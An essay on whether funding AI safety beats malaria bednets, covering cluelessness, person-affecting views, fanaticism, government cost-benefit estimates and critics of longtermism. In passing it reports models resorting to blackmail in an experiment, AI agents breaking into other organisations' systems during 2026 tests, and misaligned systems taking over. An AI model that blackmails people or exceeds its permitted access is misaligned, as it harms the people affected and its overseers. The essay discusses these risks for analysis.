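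A bigger weakness is that the calculation assumes the money does no harm. Suppose a project has a 51% chance of reducing the risk by the estimated amount and a 49% chance of increasing it by the same amount. Its expected benefit falls to a fiftieth of the original figure, which is still 80 times that of bednets on the lowest estimate of future lives. On that estimate, the project matches bednets when its chance of helping is about 50.01%, and below 50% it does enormous expected harm. A donor who is confident that AI safety matters far more than malaria might still be unable to tell whether a project's chance of helping is 51% or 49%.

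### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers call the problem of judging unforeseeable effects "cluelessness". A person who goes shopping on Monday instead of Tuesday might delay a stranger for a few seconds, which could change when the stranger's children are conceived and therefore who they are. One of their descendants could be a tyrant or a great scientist. But we have no more reason to expect a tyrant from Monday's trip than from Tuesday's, so the possibilities cancel out in expectation. This is simple cluelessness, and Greaves argued in a 2016 paper that it gives us no reason to change how we make decisions.

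She thought complex cluelessness was a much more serious problem. It arises when we have real reasons to expect important effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. For example, saving children's lives with bednets could change a country's population, economy and politics. Some of those changes might make the world safer and others more dangerous. They aren't symmetric, so we can't assume they cancel out.

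AI safety research has the same problem. A method that makes AI systems more reliable could prevent a takeover, but it could also make the systems easier to sell, which would bring more money into the industry and leave less time for other safety work. Greaves and MacAskill say it would be too pessimistic to insist that funding AI safety is as likely to backfire as to succeed. That is a good reply to simple cluelessness, which treats the two outcomes as equally likely, but it doesn't answer someone with complex cluelessness, who says they cannot tell which is more likely.

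Some philosophers think people in this position should not settle on a single probability. Suppose the evidence only narrows a project's chance of helping to between 40% and 60%, and the project would save a million lives if it helped but cause a million deaths otherwise. Its expected effect is then between 200,000 lives lost and 200,000 saved. If the project would also save 100 lives for certain, the range would barely move, and we still couldn't say whether the project was better than doing nothing.

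Andreas Mogensen argued in 2021 that if the long-run effects of our actions matter this much and are this uncertain, we may not even be able to say that a malaria charity is a better use of money than one that grants wishes to sick children. Anyone who cites complex cluelessness as a reason to prefer bednets to AI safety therefore also has to explain why it is acceptable to ignore the far future when they can't tell whether their actions will improve it.

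Greaves and MacAskill reply that even if people should use ranges of probabilities, no reasonable range includes figures as low as 0.001 lives saved per $100. They admit that this is less clear than their claim about single probabilities. Their reply is also incomplete, because they don't explain why the range should exclude the possibility that the money does net harm.

People might also favour bednets because they dislike betting on unknown odds. Greaves and MacAskill think this dislike is irrational. They add that an altruist should care about uncertainty in how the world turns out, not in how much difference they make. The risk of extinction is already very uncertain, and preparing for pandemics doesn't obviously make it more uncertain.

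### Outcomes nobody has thought of

A third kind of ignorance concerns possibilities missing from our calculations. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future. Speeding up the scientific and industrial revolutions might have been the best thing they could do, but they had no idea that either was possible. They might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by force. We may be unaware of possibilities that are just as important.

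Greaves and MacAskill give three replies. Failing to distinguish between possibilities is much like lacking any other information, and acting on the information we have can still be rational. People can also add a catch-all category, "everything I haven't thought of", and give it a probability and a value. Finally, the best available action may be one that nobody has considered, but strong longtermists need to show only that some action does far more good than distributing bednets.

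The catch-all category is useful if we can estimate its average value for each action. Anthony DiGiovanni argued in a 2025 series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum that we usually can't. He thinks that if most of what matters about an action lies in outcomes we have never imagined or can describe only vaguely, our estimate of its expected value should be so imprecise that we can't say whether the action is better than the alternatives. The third reply doesn't avoid this problem, because to know that an action does at least a certain amount of good, we have to know that its unforeseen effects don't bring the total below that amount.

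A defender could answer that some actions help people respond to surprises. Better research, for example, would help later decision-makers whatever they discovered, and medieval people who supported universities did more for science than they could have known. This answer is stronger than pointing out that people make sensible decisions about careers and children without imagining every possible outcome, because those decisions give people feedback within years and nobody gets feedback from the far future. Greaves and MacAskill argue that even if no current project beats bednets, paying for research to find one that does could be worth more than bednets or any current project, as long as governments or donors acted on the results.

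If AGI could settle the future within decades, we are also better placed than those medieval people, who would have had to predict centuries of history. We would mainly need to predict how a technology that companies are already building will develop. The record of people who have tried to influence AGI gives some idea of how hard that is.

### Did worried people help by founding AI companies?

Greaves and MacAskill name Shane Legg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman among the people who have expressed concern about superintelligence. All three helped found companies that tried to build AGI. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit meant to benefit humanity. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI staff, many of them worried about safety, started Anthropic.

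Donors and investors who shared their concerns helped pay for this. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long worried about extinction from AI, invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds longtermist work, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky, who then ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. Sam Bankman-Fried, at the time a leading longtermist donor, led a $580 million investment in Anthropic in 2022.

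One reading is that these people created the race they feared. Musk has said that he wanted OpenAI to be a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind, and worry about OpenAI then led to a third developer. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Google hurried to release its own chatbot. A safety technique also contributed. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI systems using human judgements of their behaviour, and the method later helped turn language models into popular products.

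The founders' safeguards have not been very strong either. OpenAI's non-profit board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests.

On the other reading, someone would have built these systems anyway, and it is better that their builders take the danger seriously. Google had the money, the computers and many of the best researchers, and its staff invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Greaves and MacAskill list the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI among the groups working to reduce the risk. Anthropic published the experiment in which its own model and others resorted to blackmail, and it let METR's researchers study its work from the inside.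 It also says it held back an early version of its chatbot Claude in 2022. Less worried leaders might not have taken any of these steps.

The disagreement is partly about how much sooner AGI will arrive because of these companies. If they brought it forward by two years, and each of those years would have cut the launch risk by a tenth, the risk would be 20% instead of 16.2%. The companies would then have to remove about a fifth of the higher risk through extra care to make up for the lost time. If they brought AGI forward by five years, they would have to remove about two-fifths. The lost years matter much less if, as Bostrom thinks, researchers learn little about safety until they have advanced systems to study.

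Nobody can observe what would have happened without these companies, so the evidence doesn't settle which reading is right. The founders and funders were right that AI would become enormously important and that a few people could influence its development. They had years of evidence about the technology and strong reasons to think carefully. Yet more than a decade after OpenAI's founding, well-informed people who share its founders' concerns still disagree about whether the company made a catastrophe more or less likely.

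This is a case of complex cluelessness, even though the effect is only a decade old. It is a strong reason not to assume that money spent in the name of AI safety must reduce the risk. The concern is weaker for work that does little to speed up AI. Founding a leading AI company affects how fast AI develops, how many companies compete and how careful they are, and some of these effects can raise the risk while others lower it. Testing other companies' systems for dangerous behaviour has fewer such side effects, although a good test result could still encourage a company to release a system too early.

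## Does the argument need disputed views about future people or tiny probabilities?

The comparison between AI safety and bednets counts every future life that never begins as a loss, and it multiplies a very small probability by a very large number of lives. Someone who rejects either step could accept all the figures and still prefer bednets.

### Person-affecting views and AI

On the total view, if an AI system killed everyone, the loss would include 10¹⁴ future lives on the Earth-only estimate, or 12,500 for each of the 8 billion people alive now. A person-affecting view, like Bostrom's 2026 calculation, counts only the deaths of those 8 billion people, not the lost future lives.

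Greaves and MacAskill reply that an AI catastrophe, unlike an asteroid impact, could still leave a large future population. A dictator with superintelligent AI might want a vast number of followers. A misaligned system might settle space and build a huge workforce of AI systems, which could be conscious. The population would then be large with or without the catastrophe, and people today could affect how well its members live. Someone can prefer that 10¹⁴ people live in freedom rather than under a permanent tyranny without thinking it is good to create happy people.

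However, it covers only some AI catastrophes. If a misaligned system killed everyone and filled space with unconscious machines, there would be no later population to help. Suppose only one AI catastrophe in ten would leave a large population with bad lives, and that each of these would be as bad as the original estimate assumed. If spending prevented every kind of catastrophe equally well, the Earth-only estimate for AI safety would fall from the equivalent of 100 lives saved per $100 to 10, which is still 400 times as many as bednets save.

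The argument does require giving far-future wellbeing roughly the same weight as present wellbeing. If we discounted wellbeing by 1% a year merely because it comes later, a life lived 1,000 years from now would count for about 1/21,000 of a life today. An endless future in which every year was equally good would count for only as much as 100 undiscounted years. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount of this kind would defeat their argument. Nearly all moral philosophers reject such discounting, but in one survey of economists who study the question, only 38% agreed that the rate should be zero.

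### The non-identity problem

The reply about AI also assumes that we can compare futures containing different people. Like the shopping trip described earlier, a law that slowed AI development would change when people had children, and so who was born. After a few generations, almost nobody alive would have existed without the law. So a person born under an AI-backed tyranny in 300 years could not say that we had made them worse off by failing to prevent it, because they would never have been born if we had prevented it.

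Parfit called this the non-identity problem. People with person-affecting views respond to it in two ways. On a narrow view, we cannot rank two futures that contain different people, so a free society would be no better than the tyranny. On a wide view, we can compare the people in one future with different people in the other. Suppose a free future would contain 100 trillion people with a wellbeing of 80 each, and a tyranny would contain 10 trillion other people with a wellbeing of 30 each. We match each person in the tyranny with someone in the free future, and in every pair the person in the tyranny is worse off by 50. The remaining 90 trillion people in the free future don't affect the comparison.

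Greaves and MacAskill's reply works on wide person-affecting views but not on narrow ones, which they reject as implausible. It does seem absurd that a happy world would be no better than a miserable one merely because different people live in it. But many people adopt a person-affecting view because they think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and they would have to give up that idea to accept the reply.

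### Must we choose the better future?

Even if one future is better than another, people may have no duty to bring about the better one. Greaves and MacAskill argue that they do because the stakes are high and the sacrifice is modest, as in the earlier example of the drowning child, provided that the action violates no serious rights.

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen replies to an earlier version of this argument. He grants that the far future may matter most when we rank outcomes, but doubts that this creates a duty to improve it. He imagines a woman, Hiroko, with an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be born blind, which he assumes would lower the child's wellbeing. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. Many people think she ought to wait.

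Mogensen agrees that waiting would be better, but argues that it may not be obligatory. It would be permissible for Hiroko to have the blind child if her only alternative were no child, and to have no child if her only alternative were the sighted child. It is then hard to explain why it would be wrong to have the blind child when she could have the sighted one. One explanation is that going without a child would be a great sacrifice, whereas waiting a year would not. But even if Hiroko would be equally happy with or without children, it still seems permissible for her to have the blind child when the alternative is none.

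Far more is at stake in humanity's future than in Hiroko's choice. Mogensen answers that if she may decline to wait once, she could presumably decline every time she faced the same choice. With enough repetitions, the total difference in wellbeing could be as large as we like. The step from declining once to declining every time is open to doubt. A rich person may pass up one chance to give to charity, but it doesn't follow that they may pass up every chance.

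Mogensen uses the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that justify and reasons that require to explain how an outcome can be better without anyone being obliged to bring it about. You may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to save a stranger at great risk to yourself. You may also stay at home playing video games instead of taking that risk. But you may not break the promise just to play video games. So the chance to save the stranger can justify breaking a promise, even though it can't require you to give up playing video games.

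Mogensen suggests that the happiness of people we could create might be a reason that could justify sacrifices without ever requiring them. He also describes a version in which we have a duty to avoid creating lives full of suffering, although enough good lives could justify creating some bad ones.

If this version is right, much longtermist work on AI, including work to make a good future even better, would be admirable but optional. People could still have a duty to prevent a future made up mostly of miserable digital minds. Mogensen thinks the case for a duty is weakest when the people who would otherwise exist would already live well, and expects this to be true of most attempts to improve the future. It seems much less likely to be true of attempts to prevent the worst AI outcomes.

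Greaves and MacAskill object that this kind of reasoning would also excuse governments from fighting climate change. Most of the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are. Yet governments clearly ought to act. Mogensen's defenders could say that governments owe this to people already alive, or that climate change might create lives full of suffering. But if most of the victims would still have lives worth living, this reasoning makes the duty much weaker than most people think.

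### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Suppose you can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The expected number of people saved by the gamble is:

10⁻¹² × 10¹⁸ = 1,000,000

Fanaticism is the view that any certain good, however large, is worse than a tiny chance of some sufficiently enormous good. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate it with a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a gamble that has a tiny chance of saving far more. The gamble has 1,000 times the expected value, but if you take it, the 1,000 people will almost certainly die and no one will be saved. Greaves and MacAskill consider the worry about fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

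Wilkinson (*In defense of fanaticism*, 2020) accepts the fanatical conclusion. He admits it is counterintuitive, but thinks people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

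Another objection is that maximising expected value pays off only in the long run, and nobody lives long enough to repeat long-shot gambles enough times. *Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism* describes a potion that would almost certainly kill you at once but has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving you a trillion happy years. Drinking it would give you an expected lifespan of about 1,000 years, but you would be very unlikely to live that long. Wilkinson finds this objection stronger for choices about one's own life than for moral choices. Many people make decisions that affect how well the world goes, so some of their long shots should eventually succeed.

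The best argument for fanaticism is that the alternatives are also hard to accept. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are about to die and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of 10 years, then offers further trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

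| Trades accepted | Years of happy life if you win | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade seems worth taking, but anyone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that only three responses are possible. We can be reckless and accept the final gamble, which is essentially fanaticism. We can be timid and say that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in its probability. Or we can deny that if A is better than B, and B better than C, then A must be better than C.

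If people are timid because they think value has an upper limit, their choices can depend on how well ancient societies such as Egypt fared. For example, suppose a history with *t* happy lives has value *t* / (*t* + 1,000), which can never exceed 1. We can add 1,000 happy lives for certain or take a 1% chance of adding a million. If nobody else ever lived, the certain option would be worth 0.5 and the gamble about 0.01. If a billion happy people had already lived, the gamble would add about ten times as much expected value as the certain option. Wilkinson considers this dependence deeply irrational, and defends a version of the argument against recent objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

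Recklessness has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless person must prefer even the smallest chance of an infinite good to any finite good, including a certain one. Such a person could base every decision on remote possibilities of infinite value. Tarsney prefers a middle position called permissivism, according to *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, a post about one of his papers. On this view, our preferences can be incomplete, so we don't have to rank either the long shot or the certain good above the other. People would be free to choose the long shot, but permissivism would not support strong longtermists' claim that it is better.

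### Does work on AGI rely on tiny probabilities?

Many researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 1%, which nobody would call tiny. But the gamble a donor faces depends on how likely their money is to prevent the catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate was that $1 billion would cut the risk by one part in 100,000. If smaller sums have proportional effects, the chances are:

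| Spending on AI safety | Chance of preventing a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| $1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| $10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| $100 | 1 in 1 trillion |

(Greaves and MacAskill also give 1 in 10 billion for a $10,000 donation, but write $10 billion where the calculation needs $1 billion.)

This estimate assumed a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. If the risk were 10% and the same spending removed the same share of it, every chance in the table would be 100 times larger. A person giving $10,000 would still have a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing a catastrophe. On Tarsney's deliberately low figure, even $1 million would have a 1 in 50 trillion chance.

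For society as a whole, acting on these odds doesn't seem fanatical. People wear helmets and seat belts to reduce risks of about one in a million, roughly the chance of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride or a 500-mile drive. A government that could spend $1 billion to prevent a catastrophe with ten times that probability would be making an ordinary safety decision. Small donors face much longer odds. The closest everyday example Greaves and MacAskill find is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which may reduce the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they doubt that people wear one for that reason.

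Petra Kosonen argues that longtermism survives even if we ignore very small probabilities (*Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*). One reason to agree is that small contributions add up. Suppose 100,000 people could each give $10,000, but each ignored any chance below one in a billion. None would give, and together they would lose a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Similarly, a single vote is very unlikely to decide a national election, yet few people think voting is fanatical. This reasoning is convincing if people should consider what they can achieve together, but less so if each donor should consider only the effect of their own money.

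Some people also have better odds of preventing a catastrophe than others. If 10,000 researchers together reduced the risk by one percentage point, each would reduce it by one in a million on average. The head of a leading AI company might have a far larger effect.

The larger estimates of future lives depend on speculative futures, which are a second source of tiny probabilities. This source is easier to avoid than the first, because Greaves and MacAskill's figures favour AI safety over bednets even if we count only future lives on Earth.

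### Duties to people alive now

Rights limit what people may do to improve the far future. Greaves and MacAskill deny that their argument could justify atrocities, partly because some rights may hold however much is at stake. They add that people can nearly always find another way to do about as much good. France, for instance, could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror. A government that wanted to slow AI development could regulate companies without imprisoning researchers who had broken no law. But these limits do not rule out donating to AI safety instead of buying bednets, unless people at risk of malaria have a right to the money.

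People also have special obligations to those close to them. Greaves and MacAskill allow that a parent might always be permitted to save their own child. Some philosophers think we may give extra weight to everyone alive today, as members of our own community. Suppose a donor counted each present life as much as 1,000 future ones. On the Earth-only estimate, $100 spent on AI safety would then count as much as saving 0.1 present lives, four times as many as $100 spent on bednets saves. If the original figures are right, the donor would have to value present lives more than 4,000 times as highly as future ones to prefer bednets.

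A different objection is that large numbers of small benefits should not outweigh one person's urgent need. In an example by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a man trapped under equipment at a television station is receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for an hour. Many people think we should rescue him no matter how many viewers there are, and Mogensen takes this as evidence that high stakes don't always create a duty.

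People would lose far more in an AI catastrophe than by missing a football match, so the objection applies only if a tiny chance of a huge benefit counts as a small benefit. Mogensen rejects this idea because it would require us to save one dying patient instead of vaccinating a whole population, even if the vaccine would save millions. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a British person deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could also expect to make only a tiny difference to any other individual, but might still have had a duty to fight. They concede that such examples don't involve abandoning identifiable people who could be saved. This matters less when the alternative is buying bednets than when it is treating a patient in front of us, because a donor doesn't know which children the nets will save.

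The hardest conflict is over how much people must give up. Mogensen (2021), in *Moral demands and the far future*, observes that utilitarianism seems to make duties to improve the far future override any duty to help people in extreme poverty today. *Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism*, a forum post, suggests guaranteeing a minimum level of help for people now before spending on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill allow that there may be a limit to the sacrifice morality can demand, but think rich societies are nowhere near it. Greaves and Tarsney suggest that the best opportunities to reduce risks from technology might run out once the world spent about 2% of its GDP on them. If so, a rich country could pay its share and still meet generous obligations to the poor. A donor with a fixed amount to give would still have to choose between funding AI safety and funding bednets.

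## Does concern about AGI depend on longtermism?

Someone who gives future generations no weight can still have strong reasons to worry about AGI. About 8 billion people are alive today, so reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million of them in expectation, which is more than the number of people who die from all causes in a year.

Whether a donor should then prefer AI safety to bednets depends on the cost per life saved. Bednets save a life for about $4,000. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would save 80 million present lives in expectation, so AI safety does more for people alive today if that cut costs less than $320 billion. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions, $1 billion cuts the risk by only 0.001 percentage points, which would save 80,000 present lives in expectation at $12,500 each, about three times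 the price of bednets. If the risk were 1% instead of 0.1%, and the money still removed a hundredth of it, the price would fall to $1,250 per life and AI safety would be the better choice.

The case based on present lives therefore leaves much less room for error than the longtermist one. It also depends on AGI arriving soon, because a catastrophe in 2120 would kill almost nobody who is alive now. Forecasts of AGI within a few years strengthen this case.

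### What would governments pay to protect people alive today?

Rich governments already pay far more than $4,000 to save a life. American agencies base the amount on what people pay for small reductions in risk, for example when they buy bicycle helmets or accept lower wages for safer jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death, an amount economists call the value of a statistical life.

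In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this standard method to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war) into a total risk of 17%. They then ask whether the United States should pay for a ten-year programme of disease monitoring, vaccines, arms control and AI safety research.

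| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Risk of a global catastrophe in the next decade | 1.85% |
| Average American's risk of dying in one | About 1% |
| Reduction in the risk of catastrophe from the programme | 0.1 percentage points |
| American lives saved in expectation | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life, discounted by 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Part of that value going to Americans alive today | $517 billion |
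| Cost of the programme | Less than $400 billion |

The programme passes the test even if benefits to foreigners and to Americans born later are left out. Several of these figures are deliberately unfavourable to it. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

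The size of the cut in risk is the weakest figure, because it is a judgement with no data behind it. But the programme would break even if it cut the decade's risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or a thirtieth of the total. Most of the money goes to biosecurity, which is a bigger limitation for anyone interested in AGI. Shulman and Thornley itemise about $320 billion in costs, of which at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. On their least favourable figures for the value of a life and the discount rate, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000.

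Shulman and Thornley argue that governments haven't already funded the programme, despite its good value, because a safer world benefits everyone, while anyone who campaigns for it bears most of the burden and gets little of the benefit. They put spending on catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, adds that people who expect extinction have less reason to invest in the future, so a higher risk can weaken the incentive to prevent extinction.

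### Jones's estimate for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) considers AI alone and reaches much larger sums. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If policymakers value a life at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000.

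What people should actually spend depends on how much safety the money buys. In Jones's baseline, AI brings a single 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Half of that risk is impossible to remove, and each full year's worth of GDP spent on safety halves what is left of the other half. After people have spent *X* years' worth of GDP, the risk is:

Risk = 1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5ˣ)

The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. *X* is then 1.58 and the risk falls to 0.67%. Jones changes one assumption at a time to see how much the answer depends on each.

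| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The extinction risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation as large as today's | 29.5% |

He also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including an extinction risk from 0% to 2%. On average, the best spending was 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. It was zero when the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. For example, if the risk is 0.1% and the rest of the baseline stays the same, the best spending is zero.

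That result doesn't necessarily undermine the case from present lives, even though Greaves and MacAskill also used the 0.1% figure, because Jones is much more pessimistic than they are about what money can do. In an economy the size of the United States, his baseline implies that the first $1 billion cuts extinction risk by about 1 in 8 million, whereas they assumed 1 in 100,000. If the first projects are as effective as Greaves and MacAskill assumed, some spending is justified even at a 0.1% risk.

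The largest figures are harder to believe. For the United States, 15.8% of GDP is more than $4 trillion a year, and nobody has identified enough safety projects to use that much money. Jones assumes that returns diminish smoothly, but they might fall sharply once every competent researcher had a job. Gilson (2026) quotes him as admitting that he can't give an exact figure. His more modest conclusion, that we are probably spending far too little, only requires his assumptions about returns to be roughly right at lower levels of spending.

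### Where longtermism still changes the answer

Some measures would greatly help later generations but hardly anyone alive now. Shulman and Thornley's main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a disaster and rebuild civilisation. A refuge would save few present lives, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it. They suggest spending only as much on refuges as citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion a year.

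A government of strong longtermists would go much further. It might pay researchers large salaries to abandon slightly dangerous technologies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund this. Shulman and Thornley think voters would never accept this, and that it would reduce existential risk only a little more than the cost-benefit policy. Either policy would fund the best projects, and each project leaves less risk for the others to remove. For example, if safer laboratories and better disease monitoring would each halve a 1% risk, the first one introduced removes 0.5 percentage points and the second only 0.25.

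This is a good argument about politics, but a strong longtermist can't treat the remaining difference as small. Even 0.01 percentage points of extra safety would save 10 billion lives in expectation if the future holds 10¹⁴ people. Shulman and Thornley therefore ask longtermists to commit themselves in politics to what their fellow citizens are willing to pay for. They compare this with Parfit's stranded hitchhiker, who gets a lift only if the driver believes he will pay once they reach town. Voters have little reason to work with longtermists who would drop this commitment as soon as they gained power.

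The two approaches also imply different delays to AGI. In the earlier example, the best delay was 29 years for humanity's survival but only 8 months for the life expectancy of people alive today.

They also disagree about Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. If only present people count, extinction is about 1% worse (8 billion deaths instead of 7.92 billion). If future people count too, and the survivors would have rebuilt and had 10¹⁴ descendants, extinction is more than 12,000 times worse. This disagreement affects how to divide a budget. Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war is about 50 times as likely as an existential catastrophe caused by one, so a longtermist would move some money from preventing nuclear war to reducing risks from AI and pandemics.

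Most people don't start out with the longtermist view of extinction. In a 2019 survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, only 23% judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. People might also care about extinction for other reasons, such as believing that we owe it to our ancestors not to end everything they built.

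Longtermism matters most to the case for work on lasting values and institutions. People who care only about those alive today would still want to prevent a dictatorship in their own lifetimes, but to them one that lasts a century is about as bad as one that lasts a million years. They would also care little about who owns distant galaxies or what rights digital minds will have in 300 years. If AI systems took over but kept everyone alive in comfort, the loss to present people might be modest. The cost-benefit argument therefore supports much of the work on preventing deadly accidents and misuse, but little of what Forethought recommends for making a surviving civilisation better.

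### Is longtermism part of the problem?

Some critics think longtermism has helped cause the dangers that longtermists warn about. The best-known are Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who once supported longtermism. In their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that a set of related ideologies motivates much of the effort to build AGI. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Supporters of most of these movements hope that technology will transform humanity and let our descendants spread through space. Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, whose supporters try to find the ways of doing the most good.

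Gebru and Torres trace these ideas to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of their paper, explains that they see a first wave of eugenicists who tried to control who had children and a second who hoped to improve people through biotechnology. Gebru and Torres think that racism, contempt for disabled people and other prejudices have survived in the movement to build AGI. In their view, this leads to systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while companies use talk of "safety" to avoid accountability. Instead of AGI, they want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks, which engineers can test properly.

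Longtermists can reply that the history of an idea doesn't tell us whether it is true. Shulman and Thornley's argument uses the same value of life that officials use for road safety, and a reader could accept it without having heard of transhumanism. The acronym also groups people who want AGI as soon as possible with people who want to ban it. Torres answers in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that AI's boosters and doomers have common ideological origins. This is partly right, since even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually.

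The claim about influence is better supported than the claim about eugenics. Worries about superintelligence helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and longtermist money helped to fund both. But skewed training data and commercial pressure could explain why AI systems harm marginalised groups, whatever their builders think about the distant future. The proposal to build narrower systems doesn't depend on either claim, and many people who fear an AI takeover would support it, because a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins can't plan to seize power.

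### AlgorithmWatch's criticisms

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They agree that future people matter and that AI may bring serious long-term risks, but they object to how longtermists reason about those risks.

One complaint is that people who treat AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it and ask only how to align it. This is true of some company leaders but less fair to longtermists, who have spent years arguing about bans and pauses.

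Loi and colleagues also object to putting precise numbers on unprecedented events. They argue that a survey of AI researchers collects personal opinions, unlike repeated coin tosses, which reveal an actual frequency. Multiplying a 1% guess by a nearly infinite future then makes the risk outweigh any present concern. Longtermists can answer that governments must also guess the chance of nuclear war, and that their decisions still depend on a guess if they refuse to state a number. But the complaint about multiplication is fair when the conclusion depends mostly on the number of future lives, and leaving those lives out of the calculation answers it.

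Loi and colleagues also object that formal methods favour whatever is easy to count, so dignity, justice and human rights get too little weight. This objection applies to Shulman and Thornley's argument even though it leaves out future lives, because a cost-benefit test could still approve mass surveillance if it saved enough lives. A government would need to protect rights separately, before comparing costs.

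They add that longtermists may neglect dangers with complicated causes. For example, human rights abuses could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against a later threat. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), itself part of existential risk research, similarly argues that harms from existing AI systems could make other existential risks worse. More recent work on coups and gradual disempowerment partly addresses this criticism.

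Loi and colleagues are also concerned about money and access. They report that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that its fellowship programme placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement is evidence of access, but not that the fellow changed any policy. Loi and colleagues also think companies like to discuss extinction because it doesn't threaten their profits. This became harder to believe in 2026, when OpenAI paused training and shelved a release over safety concerns.

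### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

AI already causes harm through biased decisions, disinformation and lost jobs. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial telling people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes this advice, which makes most sense if concern about one kind of risk reduces concern about the other.

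In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this with three online survey experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans before collecting data. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns.

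Whichever headlines they saw, people were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophic risks, but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that each person has a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, argues that worries about AI usually go together.

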